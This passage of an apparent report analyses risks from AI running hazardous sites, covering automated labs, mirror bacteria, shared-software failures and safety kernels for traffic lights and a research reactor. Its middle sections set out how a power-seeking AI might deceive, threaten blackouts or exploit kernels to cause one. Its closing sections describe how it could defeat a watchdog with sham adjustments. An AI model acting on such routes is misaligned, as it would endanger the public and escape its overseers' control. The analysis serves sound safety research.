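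The project's paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that people's work was mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials. Before the robots could run a design, software checked it to reject experiments that the equipment could not run. The checks R&D World lists include the layout of the sample plates, the controls, the volumes and whether the reagents were in stock. Catching an experiment that was feasible but dangerous would need a different kind of check, though there was little reason to have one for mixtures with nothing alive in them.

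The A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes new materials by mixing and baking powders, runs overnight with nobody in the room. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the work halts, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely through the lab's cameras, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). The lab goes through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still set its direction and verify its results, and they have had reason to check. After a 2023 paper reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials, outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new, and the journal later corrected the paper.

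Work with ordinary biology equipment is less advanced. In *LabApprentice* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a laboratory robot and its instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged whether each step had met its criteria. *BioAgent* (2026) tested a two-armed robot, which completed a 20-step protocol in 66% of attempts and a 31-step protocol in 58%. If every step were equally likely to fail, each would succeed about 98% of the time, and the robot would finish a 200-step protocol in only 2–3% of attempts.

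*BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) similarly says that automated laboratories in general suit large numbers of standardised tasks but adapt poorly to open-ended biology. A September survey, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), finds that language models can close parts of the cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing, but only within a limited set of equipment.

Whether such a laboratory counts as autonomous depends on the measure used. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) grades systems by the largest feedback loop they can reliably complete without needing a person to make a decision. A laboratory can rank high on that scale even if people still move all the materials by hand. The scale is reasonable for scientific productivity, but the danger from a rogue AI also depends on who handles the materials, because a person who has to fetch a material can ask what it is for and refuse.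 That protection weakens as robots take over this work, and it may already be weak if staff load whatever the software requests without knowing the purpose.

Neither the Ginkgo experiment nor the A-Lab could have started an epidemic, because neither worked with anything that spreads. But both show that an AI can direct a laboratory through many rounds of experiments with little human judgement between them. If a company or government gave an AI the same role in a high-containment laboratory, the AI would be directing experiments on agents that can spread.

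### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses only one form. DNA is right-handed, and proteins are made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. It cannot evolve from existing life, and nobody has made one in a laboratory.

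Much of the biological world recognises bacteria by the shape of their molecules. Adamala and colleagues, 38 scientists in all, argue that a mirror bacterium could therefore evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species. Most of the group had doubted the risk at first, and some had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, but they now recommend that nobody do so.

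If they are right, the obstacles that make extinction from a human disease unlikely would be much weaker. A mirror bacterium would not need to spread from person to person, so it would not die out as people became scarce. It could live in soil and water, repeatedly infect survivors, including those in isolated communities, and destroy the crops and animals they ate. The group considered countermeasures, such as new antibiotics and resistant crops, and concluded that nobody could deploy them widely enough. John Glass, a synthetic biologist in the group, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that none of them had found a countermeasure likely to save the biosphere.

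Other scientists doubt the premise. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in the same article that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones and would not survive well. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that the evidence for immune evasion is not strong. He pointed out that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should also work against mirror bacteria. But Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies.

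These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an immune system might respond to one mirror molecule and miss another. They don't show how it would respond to a whole living mirror cell. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports on a September 2025 workshop at the US National Academies, where participants with a wide range of views said that they lacked significant evidence for assessing the threat. One suggested that natural barriers might limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. Researchers can test mirror molecules safely, but the most informative experiment would require the organism itself.

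There is more agreement that the technology is not close. Adamala and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it was at least a decade away, and the experts that BBC Science Focus consulted in July 2026 put it at 10 to 30 years. Sebastian Oehm, who works on mirror proteins and co-authored the 2024 warning, told the magazine that scientists have neither the ingredients for a mirror cell nor the recipe. One expert in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) dismisses the threat altogether because nobody has come close to making such an organism. That is a good reason to think the danger is not immediate, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the organism would be. The estimates are also judgements about how quickly scientists can overcome hard technical problems, so laboratories that run experiments a hundred times as fast might shorten them.

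Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment to create a mirror organism succeeds. At an automated site, a rule against releasing the organism would therefore come too late, and the AI would have to be unable to make it at all.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful, and explicitly includes the creation of mirror organisms. It encourages, but does not require, institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight. The prohibition excludes most purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, but it applies once a federally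 funded researcher proposes to build what was designed.

### Verdicts by type of site

A chemical plant could not cause an existential catastrophe by itself, because the amount of chemicals it stores and produces limits the harm. It probably could not cause even a global catastrophe. The realistic worst case is thousands or tens of thousands of deaths, which is enough to justify protecting it well.

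The same is true of a power reactor. It can contaminate land far beyond its own region, but the contamination thins as it spreads and does not grow.

A dam could kill more people than either, perhaps millions if it stood above a densely populated valley. That could approach a global catastrophe, but the flood would end when the reservoir was empty, and most of humanity lives far from its path.

At worst, a high-containment biology laboratory could realistically cause a global catastrophe. Extinction is unlikely, because some people would escape infection and an AI confined to the laboratory could not pursue them. But unlike with a chemical plant, nobody can put a firm upper limit on the harm.

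A site able to make mirror bacteria is the only one of the five that might cause an existential catastrophe with a single release. No such site exists, and scientists disagree about whether the organism would survive and spread. If the warnings are correct, no safeguard used after the organism exists would be reliable enough, and the safest course is never to build the site.

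## Whether many automated facilities could do so together

No single chemical plant, power reactor or dam holds enough material or energy to threaten humanity, but one piece of software can run thousands of them. Copying a controlling AI to another site costs little, and a company that trusts a model at one refinery has good reason to install it at others. A flaw in the shared software might then misdirect many sites at once. An AI seeking power might deliberately use plants, grids and factories. People might also slowly lose control of an economy run by automated industry, without any accident.

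### One flaw at many sites

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause disables several units or safeguards together. Four things would have to be true for such a failure to become a catastrophe for humanity:

1. Many hazardous sites run the same model or receive the same updates.
2. A flaw makes the AI control them unsafely at about the same time.
3. The other safeguards fail at most of those sites.
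4. The combined harm is global, and humanity cannot recover from it.

The risk of many plants failing together depends heavily on whether they share software. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a period of unsafe control. If the failures are independent, an average of one plant fails each year. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 9 million, and the chance that all of them do is effectively zero.

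Now suppose that 1% of each plant's failure chance comes from a shared cause that strikes every plant. Reliability engineers often write this fraction as β. With p as the yearly failure chance of one plant, the chance that all 1,000 fail together is

β × p = 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000 a year. The average number of failures is still one a year, of which separate causes account for 0.99 and the shared cause for 0.01. An inspector who counted failures would probably see no difference for thousands of years, so the only practical way to estimate β is to look for what the plants have in common.

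The model leaves out the protection layers. If the trip at each plant works independently of the AI and fails one time in a hundred, a loss of control at 1,000 plants would lead to about ten major accidents. If each were as deadly as the highest estimate for Bhopal, they would kill 220,000 people. If the shared cause also disabled the trips, 1,000 such accidents would kill 22 million. That would be a global catastrophe, but it is far from enough to kill everyone, and few plants have as many people living next to them as Bhopal did.

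The model also assumes the shared cause affects either every plant or none, whereas a real flaw might affect only plants with a certain type of pump. It keeps β constant, although every update could introduce a flaw, and it leaves out attackers, who would look for one. It also omits the indirect harm from losing many plants at once, such as shortages of fuel, fertiliser or the chlorine that makes water safe to drink.

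The reasoning is reversed for biological laboratories, because one escape may be enough. If 1,000 laboratories each had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of releasing a dangerous organism, the chance of at least one release a year would be 63% if they failed independently, but only 1 in 1,000 if they could only fail together. Making such laboratories more varied therefore offers little protection. The risk depends mainly on how many there are and how often each one fails.

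#### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, Falcon, a program made by the US security company CrowdStrike to protect computers against attack, was the shared cause of computer failures worldwide. On Windows machines, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system (unrelated to a safety kernel). This lets it block harmful programs early, but an error there can crash the whole computer.

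CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection rule, introduced in February, that had 21 fields when the code feeding it data supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first rules accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read it. One of two new rules sent out on 19 July required a specific value there. CrowdStrike's checking software was also written for 21 values, so it approved the rule. Falcon then tried to read the 21st value, which did not exist, and Windows crashed.

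CrowdStrike's faulty file was available for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The harm was still broad because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file quickly, but staff had to repair the crashed computers by hand, one at a time. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned hospital networks from outside and detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 affected services they found, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most services recovered within six hours, but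 about 8% were down for more than two days.

Heavy industry was only lightly affected. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), an insurance firm's estimate of direct losses at the largest US companies, attributes about $860 million to airlines but only $36 million to manufacturers, although manufacturers had more revenue than any other sector. Tully and colleagues mention brief shutdowns at some factories and ports. Six US grid operators reported that power was flowing normally or reliably, although one of them, ISO New England, told Public Power Current, a trade news service, that it had to restore some internal systems.

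#### How similar the plants are

Sceptics can point to this record. Plants differ in their equipment, software and chemistry, and many of their safeguards are local. A relief valve, for example, receives no software updates. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* notes that computers running Linux or macOS were not affected because they did not use the faulty file, which shows that variety among systems can limit the damage from a shared flaw.

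The outage is weaker evidence about AI control, because Falcon protected computers rather than running the plants, and its failure mostly stopped those computers from working. A flawed controlling AI could keep working and send bad setpoints, which may be harder to notice than a blank screen. Plants may also be less varied than they look. Energy Central, an energy industry site, warns that a few suppliers dominate control systems and that engineers' workstations accept automatic updates on trust. After the outage, the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Building a Resilient World* listed security tools among the possible single points of failure at industrial sites.

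Buying AI from several suppliers may not solve the problem. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that found apparently independent AI systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions. Cloud computing is one shared dependency. In a seminar presentation, Woods (2025) cites outages at Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare within about a month, in which one breakdown could disable many apparently unrelated services. If two plants used different models in the same data centre, one outage could disable the AI at both.

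Some evidence suggests that the models are less alike than they appear. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, compared language models on 27,842 test items and found that they often failed the same ones. But after correction for item difficulty, the typical correlation between their failures was about zero. A later test of ten model services found a small remaining dependence between model families, and a severe conflict in the instructions made joint failures more than four times as common. The developer's name barely predicted which models failed together.

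These were language tasks, so the numbers cannot be used as a β for chemical plants. They are still a reason to look for conditions that are hard for every controller and affect many plants at once, such as a heatwave that warms the cooling water across a whole region. A second AI that checks the first may not help in such conditions. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that when similar systems all make the same error, an operator sees only that they agree.

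Companies can reduce the risk cheaply by updating a few plants first and waiting before they update the rest. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after the outage, and they would probably have limited the damage. They work less well when a flaw stays hidden until an outside event triggers it. CrowdStrike's mismatch went unnoticed for five months, through several successful releases. A learned controller could have a flaw that appears only in its first severe winter, after every plant has received the same version.

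A safety kernel at one plant would protect that plant if the flaw was in the AI and not in the kernel, but it wouldn't protect the other 999. Kernels at every plant could prevent most of the releases, but identical kernels might share a flaw. They might also shut down hundreds of plants at once. That is far better than hundreds of explosions, but even if power stations shut down safely, losing their electricity can be dangerous for a city.

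### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however carefully people run them. Williams and Yampolskiy explain in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) that this normal accident theory applies to systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot follow and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. Centralising control makes a system simpler but couples its parts more tightly, and decentralising it does the reverse, so a large organisation cannot get rid of both problems.

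A shared AI would couple plants that used to be separate, such as two refineries on different continents that otherwise have few ways to disrupt each other. The AI may also make each plant harder to understand. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an example from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers began to use controllers that adjusted their own model of the plant as they ran. In long calm periods, the readings contained too little information to keep the model accurate, so it drifted until the controller suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation produced more informative readings, the model corrected itself, and the plant settled down again. Designers could not predict this behaviour because it appeared only when the controller was running a real plant.

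Research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, reached a more hopeful conclusion. These organisations do complex, dangerous work for long periods without a major accident. They train constantly, often in simulators, and keep backups for people and equipment. They let the staff closest to a problem make decisions, but a strong common culture keeps those decisions consistent. This combines central and local control, which Perrow had thought impossible.

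Williams and Yampolskiy recount how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by looking at how organisations change over time. An organisation may start out highly reliable, but years without an accident make people complacent, and everyday practice drifts away from the written procedures. When something unusual then requires close coordination, the staff can no longer provide it. Shrivastava and colleagues also point out that an accident can be inevitable in theory but irrelevant in practice, if the system is likely to be gone before it happens.

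At 1 in 100,000 a year, the mass failure in the calculation would happen eventually if the plants ran for ever, but the chance over a century is only about 0.1%. Perrow's theory therefore cannot show that a mass failure is likely without some estimate of how strongly the plants are coupled. The high-reliability research is only partly reassuring, because the successes it describes depended on experienced people who noticed small problems and intervened. An automated plant needs fewer such people and gives them less practice. Operators also could not learn from earlier mass failures, since the first might be the worst accident in the industry's history.

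### An AI that uses industry to gain power

Unlike a faulty update, which strikes at random, an AI seeking power could choose which sites to target and when. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual version of this scenario as one in which a misaligned AI acts abruptly to gain a decisive strategic advantage, possibly after a period of deception. By controlling industry, such an AI could threaten people with blackouts or toxic releases, and could also obtain the chips, robots and electricity it needed to expand.

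For this to end in existential catastrophe, the AI would first have to pursue power, either for its own sake or, as Bengio describes, as a step towards some other goal. It would not have to hate people. *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI* makes the same point by analogy with gorillas, which people have endangered through indifference, by pursuing projects that gorillas cannot understand or influence. The analogy explains why indifference could be enough, but it is not evidence that AI will gain a similar advantage over people. The recent hacking incidents are better evidence of AI's abilities than of its motives.

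The AI would also need control of many sites, either granted by their owners or gained by breaking in. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, transport and communications. They expect it to replace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with.

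Control of the sites would then have to give the AI power that people could not take back. The AI has a serious weakness here because it depends on the infrastructure it would be threatening. Pendleton and colleagues note that AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. An AI that blacked out a continent might disable itself, and it would need people to repair whatever broke.

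An AI could avoid part of this problem by threatening a blackout without causing one, or by sparing the regions that hold its own computers. It could also wait until robots did more of the maintenance. That would be a long wait, since robots still often fail at routine laboratory protocols, and maintaining a power station is much harder. The objection is strong now, but it will weaken as automated maintenance improves.

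Finally, the AI's position would have to be permanent. People could disconnect sites, run some by hand and destroy others, and they would have strong reasons to accept the resulting losses. Whether that would end the AI's control depends mostly on how capable the AI is and what else it controls, such as weapons, communications and money. Hazardous plants are at most one part of this route, which could succeed or fail without them.

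A kernel at one plant would prevent an AI from ordering that plant to release its contents, but the AI could turn to a plant without a kernel. Even if every plant had one, the kernels would check only whether each plant was operating safely, not what its products were for, so a factory could make robots for a hostile AI without breaking any safety rules.

An AI could use the safety kernels to cause a blackout. If it pushed hundreds of power stations towards their limits, each kernel would correctly shut down its station, and the region would lose electricity. Preventing this would require grid-wide limits, such as a cap on how much generating capacity any one system may control.

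### An economy that no longer needs people

Human control could also disappear without a software flaw or an AI seeking power. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI but no single person or machine is the cause. In one, companies automate their management as well as their factories because those that do outcompete the rest. These companies trade more and more with each other and form a "production web" that can keep running without outside companies. By the time people realise that the web is not serving them, they depend on it too much to stop it. The web eventually uses up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

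It is unclear why the owners in this story would let the disaster happen. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be as automated and efficient as its competitors, and it would have no obvious reason to destroy the water its shareholders drink. If every company had such an AI, competition alone would not seem to explain the disaster. But shareholders can want profits from a company and still suffer from what all companies do together, as they already do with pollution. Laws can deal with that if governments still answer to people.

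Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments might stop doing so. In their account, economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. States also need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. If AI did the work, companies and states would need people less, and people would lose much of their influence. The losses would reinforce each other, since companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

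Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might stay rich but have little say in the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer afford necessities, because AI systems would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, and they think a permanent loss of influence could also lead to extinction. Making each AI obey its designers would not be enough to prevent this, because the designers would face the same competitive pressure.

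Industrial plants matter here because their operators can refuse an order, go on strike or take a unit back into manual control, as they could at Yokkaichi. A company that stops employing operators removes that check, and after a generation there may be nobody left who knows how to run the plant by hand.

The main reply is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' account every feedback loop makes matters worse. The account leaves out the social conflict, political movements and organised opposition that new technologies have often provoked. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, saying that anyone who resists the pressure to automate will lose out to those who do not. That is convincing for a single company, but less so for a country that can impose the same rule on all its companies, unless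 it is competing with other countries.

Jedlička does not conclude that the future will be safe, because fear of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are sceptical for a different reason. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they reject the idea that artificial general intelligence promises a bureaucracy truly without humans.

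Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society, but expect it to do so only as fast as people and organisations change. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and they call for much more work on resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. The record in hazardous industry fits their view so far. After four successful years, the AI at Yokkaichi still controls only one column. Slow adoption gives societies time to pass laws, keep skilled operators and test backups, which would also help against a shared flaw or a hostile AI. But it only gives them time, and control could still be lost gradually.

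A safety kernel would not address this route, even if every plant had one. Each plant could stay inside its safe operating envelope while the economy around it gradually stopped serving people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen in society, through decisions about how to integrate AI and how to ensure people can still meet their basic needs.

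## What a safety kernel is and which dangers it can rule out

A safety kernel guards against harmful commands to hazardous equipment, a much narrower danger than a gradual loss of human influence. Every command to the equipment must pass through the kernel, which enforces its rules whatever the other software does. If the AI at a chemical plant orders a drain valve to open, the kernel receives the order first and either passes it to the valve or refuses it.

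### From secret files to reactors

The idea comes from computer security. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted computers that could hold secret files and still serve users who had no clearance to read them. Testing such a machine by trying to break in proves little when the attempts fail, because it may still have a flaw nobody has found. The Air Force's analysts proposed routing every request for information through one small piece of software, the security kernel. Engineers could then check that piece thoroughly instead of the whole machine.

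Ammann (1994) explains in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* that designers of security kernels assume a malicious adversary wrote all the other software on the computer to get past the kernel. A guarantee that holds under this assumption does not depend on anyone understanding the other software, which is why the idea appeals to people worried about an AI whose aims nobody can determine.

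In *Kernels for Safety?* (1989), first presented in 1986, the computer scientist John Rushby asked whether the same structure could protect people as well as secrets. He concluded that it could guarantee that "certain faults of commission will not occur". A fault of commission means doing something harmful, such as draining a tank of acid onto the floor. The guarantee does not cover faults of omission, which are failures to do something needed, such as turning on the cooling when a vessel heats up.

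Kevin Wika and John Knight at the University of Virginia developed the proposal into a working design while writing software for an experimental brain surgery device. *A Safety Kernel Architecture* (Wika and Knight, 1994) describes a kernel that runs alongside a large amount of software that is unreliable or has unknown properties. *On the enforcement of software safety policies* (Wika and Knight, 1995) analyses which rules such a kernel should enforce and what it needs in order to enforce them dependably.

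Other designs of the period were also called safety kernels, but many only offered safety services that worked if the main program used them properly. Knight and Wika call this a critical distinction in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*. It matters even more with a rogue AI, which could choose not to call the service. The same distinction has come up again in software for AI agents. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) criticises rival products because they let the agent decide whether to invoke the control.

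A kernel also has to stay small, or engineers gain nothing by concentrating their checks on it. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) complained that security kernels tended to be large, complex and unstructured.

### Rushby's two conditions

By Ammann's account, Rushby set two conditions for a kernel to guarantee a safety rule. The kernel must control every variable that the rule mentions, and nothing that happens outside the kernel may be able to make the rule false. Rushby expressed the requirement about outside events as

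∀α ∈ op*: P(α)

where op is the set of operations that any part of the system can perform, inside or outside the kernel, op* is the set of all sequences of those operations, and P is the safety rule. In words, the rule holds for every sequence α of operations, however long it is and whatever order they come in. Nothing in the formula refers to the AI's goals or abilities. A brilliant and hostile AI can do no more than choose a sequence, and the rule holds for all of them.

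Engineers can prove this by induction. They show that the rule holds when the system starts, and that each of the seven operations, taken alone, leaves the rule true if it was true before. These short proofs cover sequences of any length. Engineers could not test every sequence, because seven operations can form about 80 million billion different sequences of 20 steps. Operations outside the kernel need no proof if they cannot change the kernel's variables.

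#### The traffic lights

Ammann tested the idea on traffic lights, whose control software is harder to write than most drivers would guess. The source code of a real controller could exceed 10 megabytes, and in one study that Ammann cites, most versions of a traffic light program contained hidden faults that could have caused accidents. Ammann's kernel has seven operations, such as turning a light green, and enforces four rules:

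- Of any two conflicting directions, at least one has a red light.
- A light leaves red only after the conflicting directions have been red for a set clearance time.
- A light stays yellow for a set time before it changes.
- After an error, the junction flashes its warning lights for a minimum period before normal operation can resume.

Suppose the clearance time is 2 seconds, and the controller requests a green light for north–south traffic 1.5 seconds after the east–west light turned red. The kernel itself records when each light changes, so it can work out that the request is too early and reject it. It would accept the same request half a second later.

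Ammann also worked through a known bug in a published traffic light program. The program correctly turned the east–west light yellow and then red before giving north–south traffic a green light, but when switching back, it turned the north–south light straight from green to red. With the kernel in place, the program would still have sent that command, but the kernel would have blocked it because the light had not been yellow.

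Ammann deliberately left out a rule about how long a light must stay green. Cutting a green light short causes no collision, and an approaching ambulance may require it. Leaving out rules like this keeps the kernel small enough for people to read, which makes mistakes easier to find. The published excerpt of the program, for example, has the lists of operating modes and error states the wrong way round. A careful reader can spot this on one page, and a compiler would reject it, but similar mistakes are much harder to find in 10 megabytes of code.

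The kernel does not ensure that the lights ever change. If the controller stops sending commands, one direction stays green, traffic in the other waits indefinitely, and all four rules still hold. Ammann notes that interrupted service at a junction is itself a safety concern, but it is much safer than green lights in both directions. In a chemical reactor, a controller that stops sending commands could lead to a runaway reaction.

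### How a kernel differs from similar safeguards

Before Ammann proposed the kernel, traffic lights already had a separate hardware safety device, the Malfunction Management Unit, which monitors the signals and switches the junction to flashing mode if it detects a conflict. Ammann argues for having both the unit and the kernel, because each catches problems that the other misses.

The kernel uses timings specific to the junction, while the hardware unit applies the same minimum of 2.6 seconds everywhere. If a traffic engineer specifies 4 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of clearance for one direction, the conflicting light should wait 6 seconds. The hardware unit would accept a wait of 5 seconds, which the kernel would reject. The kernel also acts before the signals change, so drivers may never notice the fault, and it leaves a record that clearly identifies the software as the source.

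The kernel controls only the commands sent to the lamps, so it can guarantee that it never orders two conflicting greens. Rushby's requirement that the kernel control every variable in the rule explains why it cannot guarantee that two greens never light up. A short circuit could light both even when every command was correct, and only a device that watches the lamps would detect it. The hardware unit also handles power failures and voltage spikes.

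A safety instrumented system does the same job in a chemical plant as the hardware unit at a junction. It responds to the state of the plant, whereas a kernel intercepts commands and can refuse one before it has any physical effect. The two overlap if the kernel can also order a shutdown, but a plant that replaced its safety instrumented system with a kernel would still lose protection against a valve that sticks open by itself.

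A kill switch stops the AI, either by hand or automatically. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists an automatic version called "tripwiring", which shuts the AI down if it becomes too dangerous. In a hazardous plant, this may remove control that the plant still needs. If the AI was adjusting the cooling water, the valve stays where the AI last set it while the vessel keeps heating up. A kernel can leave the AI running and refuse only the dangerous commands.

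Developers also train AI models to refuse harmful requests, but this puts the check inside the system being checked. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) warns against this in conventional software, because a task that performs an action wrongly will probably monitor it wrongly too. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that operate laboratory instruments. A model may misinterpret the limits in its instructions, so staff should treat it as a fallible operator and, wherever possible, enforce limits on speed, travel and exposure in the instrument's own control layer. Trained refusals still have an advantage over a kernel, because a model may recognise and decline a dangerous action that no rule covers.

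### The rules of a research reactor

Knight and Wika studied what rules a kernel would need at a real hazardous facility, the research reactor on their campus at the University of Virginia. The reactor produced up to 2 megawatts of heat from 20 to 25 fuel assemblies at the bottom of a pool of water. Control rods absorb neutrons and slow the nuclear reaction. Three of the reactor's rods could shut it down in an emergency, a procedure called a scram, and a fourth, the regulating rod, made fine adjustments to the power.

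A preliminary analysis identified 43 safety rules, and Knight and Wika expected the number to rise as the work continued. The nine rules they published as examples place very different demands on a kernel.

| Published rule | Type of rule | What the kernel must do |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the control rods no faster than 1.5 mm per second | Forbidden action | Refuse the command |
| Withdraw a safety rod only if the low-power neutron detector reads at least 2 counts per second | Forbidden action | Refuse the command |
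| Scram if power exceeds 125% of the maximum | Required shutdown | Order the scram |
| Scram if the main coolant flow falls below 3,400 litres per minute | Required shutdown | Order the scram |
| Scram if the water entering the reactor exceeds 105 °F (41 °C) | Required shutdown | Order the scram |
| Scram if the pool level falls below 19 ft 3¼ in (5.87 m) | Required shutdown | Order the scram |
| Scram if radiation at the reactor face exceeds 2 milliroentgens per hour | Required shutdown | Order the scram |
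| Adjust the regulating rod at least once per second, based on the power | Required continuing action | Make the adjustment if the controller does not |
| When the control settings change, the reactor must respond accordingly | Check for faults | Detect the lack of response and act on it |

The forbidden actions are the easiest to rule out, because the kernel only has to block them. An AI could obey the speed limit on the rods and still withdraw one all the way, so the limit does not keep the reactor safe by itself. At the maximum speed, withdrawing a rod with 600 mm of travel would take 400 seconds. The limit keeps the power from rising too quickly, and the scram at 125% then stops it from rising too far.

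The kernel cannot carry out the required shutdowns with a veto alone. If the pool is leaking and the AI does nothing, the kernel has no command to refuse, so it needs its own access to the water level reading and its own means of scramming the reactor. Engineers can often design such a shutdown to work as a kind of refusal. In many pool reactors, electromagnets hold the safety rods above the core, so the rods fall in as soon as the current stops. If the current flows only while the kernel permits it, the kernel can scram the reactor by withholding permission. This works when the plant moves to a safe state without further help, but not when safety depends on a pump that must keep running.

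The regulating rod is an even harder case. A kernel that can only refuse commands cannot move the rod, so it is no help if the AI stops sending them. The kernel could use a watchdog timer, which starts a countdown after each adjustment and scrams the reactor if the next one is late. This would keep the reactor safe when the AI stops sending commands, but only by shutting it down.

Even then, a hostile AI could defeat the timer by sending a tiny, useless adjustment every second. The rule requires each adjustment to be based on the power, so the kernel would have to check whether each one was right. To do that, it would need to calculate a suitable position for the rod. A component that can do this is almost a backup controller, which is a simple, well-understood controller that takes over when the main one is overruled.

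A safety kernel cannot make the reactor respond to its controls when a motor is broken. It can only detect the failure and order a shutdown. Similarly, it cannot guarantee that the water level in the pool never falls, only that the reactor does not keep running after it does.

In later doctoral work, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, Wika used the brain surgery device and the reactor as case studies and concluded that a kernel could feasibly enforce a significant set of rules, those "directly related to device operation". Most of the published reactor rules fit that description, but rules about what the staff know or decide do not.

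### What a monitor can enforce

Rushby had argued informally that kernels could prevent bad events but not guarantee good ones. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gave this conclusion a firmer mathematical basis. Schneider considered a monitor that watches a program step by step and whose only power is to halt the program before its next step.

Such a monitor knows what the program has done but not what it will do. If it is going to stop a violation, it must act after a finite number of steps. It can therefore only enforce rules for which every violation happens at an identifiable step, after which nothing could put it right. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. If G is the set of program runs that obey the rule, then

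σ ∉ G ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ G

If a run σ breaks the rule, then for some i, the first i steps of σ followed by any continuation τ also break the rule.

The term "safety property" is narrower than safety in the everyday sense. "The AI never withdraws a rod faster than 1.5 mm per second" is a safety property, but "After an alarm, the AI eventually restores the cooling" is not, although engineers would call it a safety requirement. However long the AI has delayed, it could still restore the cooling at the next step, so the monitor can never detect a violation. If the monitor halted the AI anyway, the AI would never restore the cooling.

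A deadline turns this requirement into a safety property, since "within ten minutes" is broken once ten minutes have passed. But a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program halts. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the limit were a number of program steps instead, the monitor could enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps. The monitor also cannot enforce the rule about adjusting the regulating rod every second, because the second passes whether or not the program is running.

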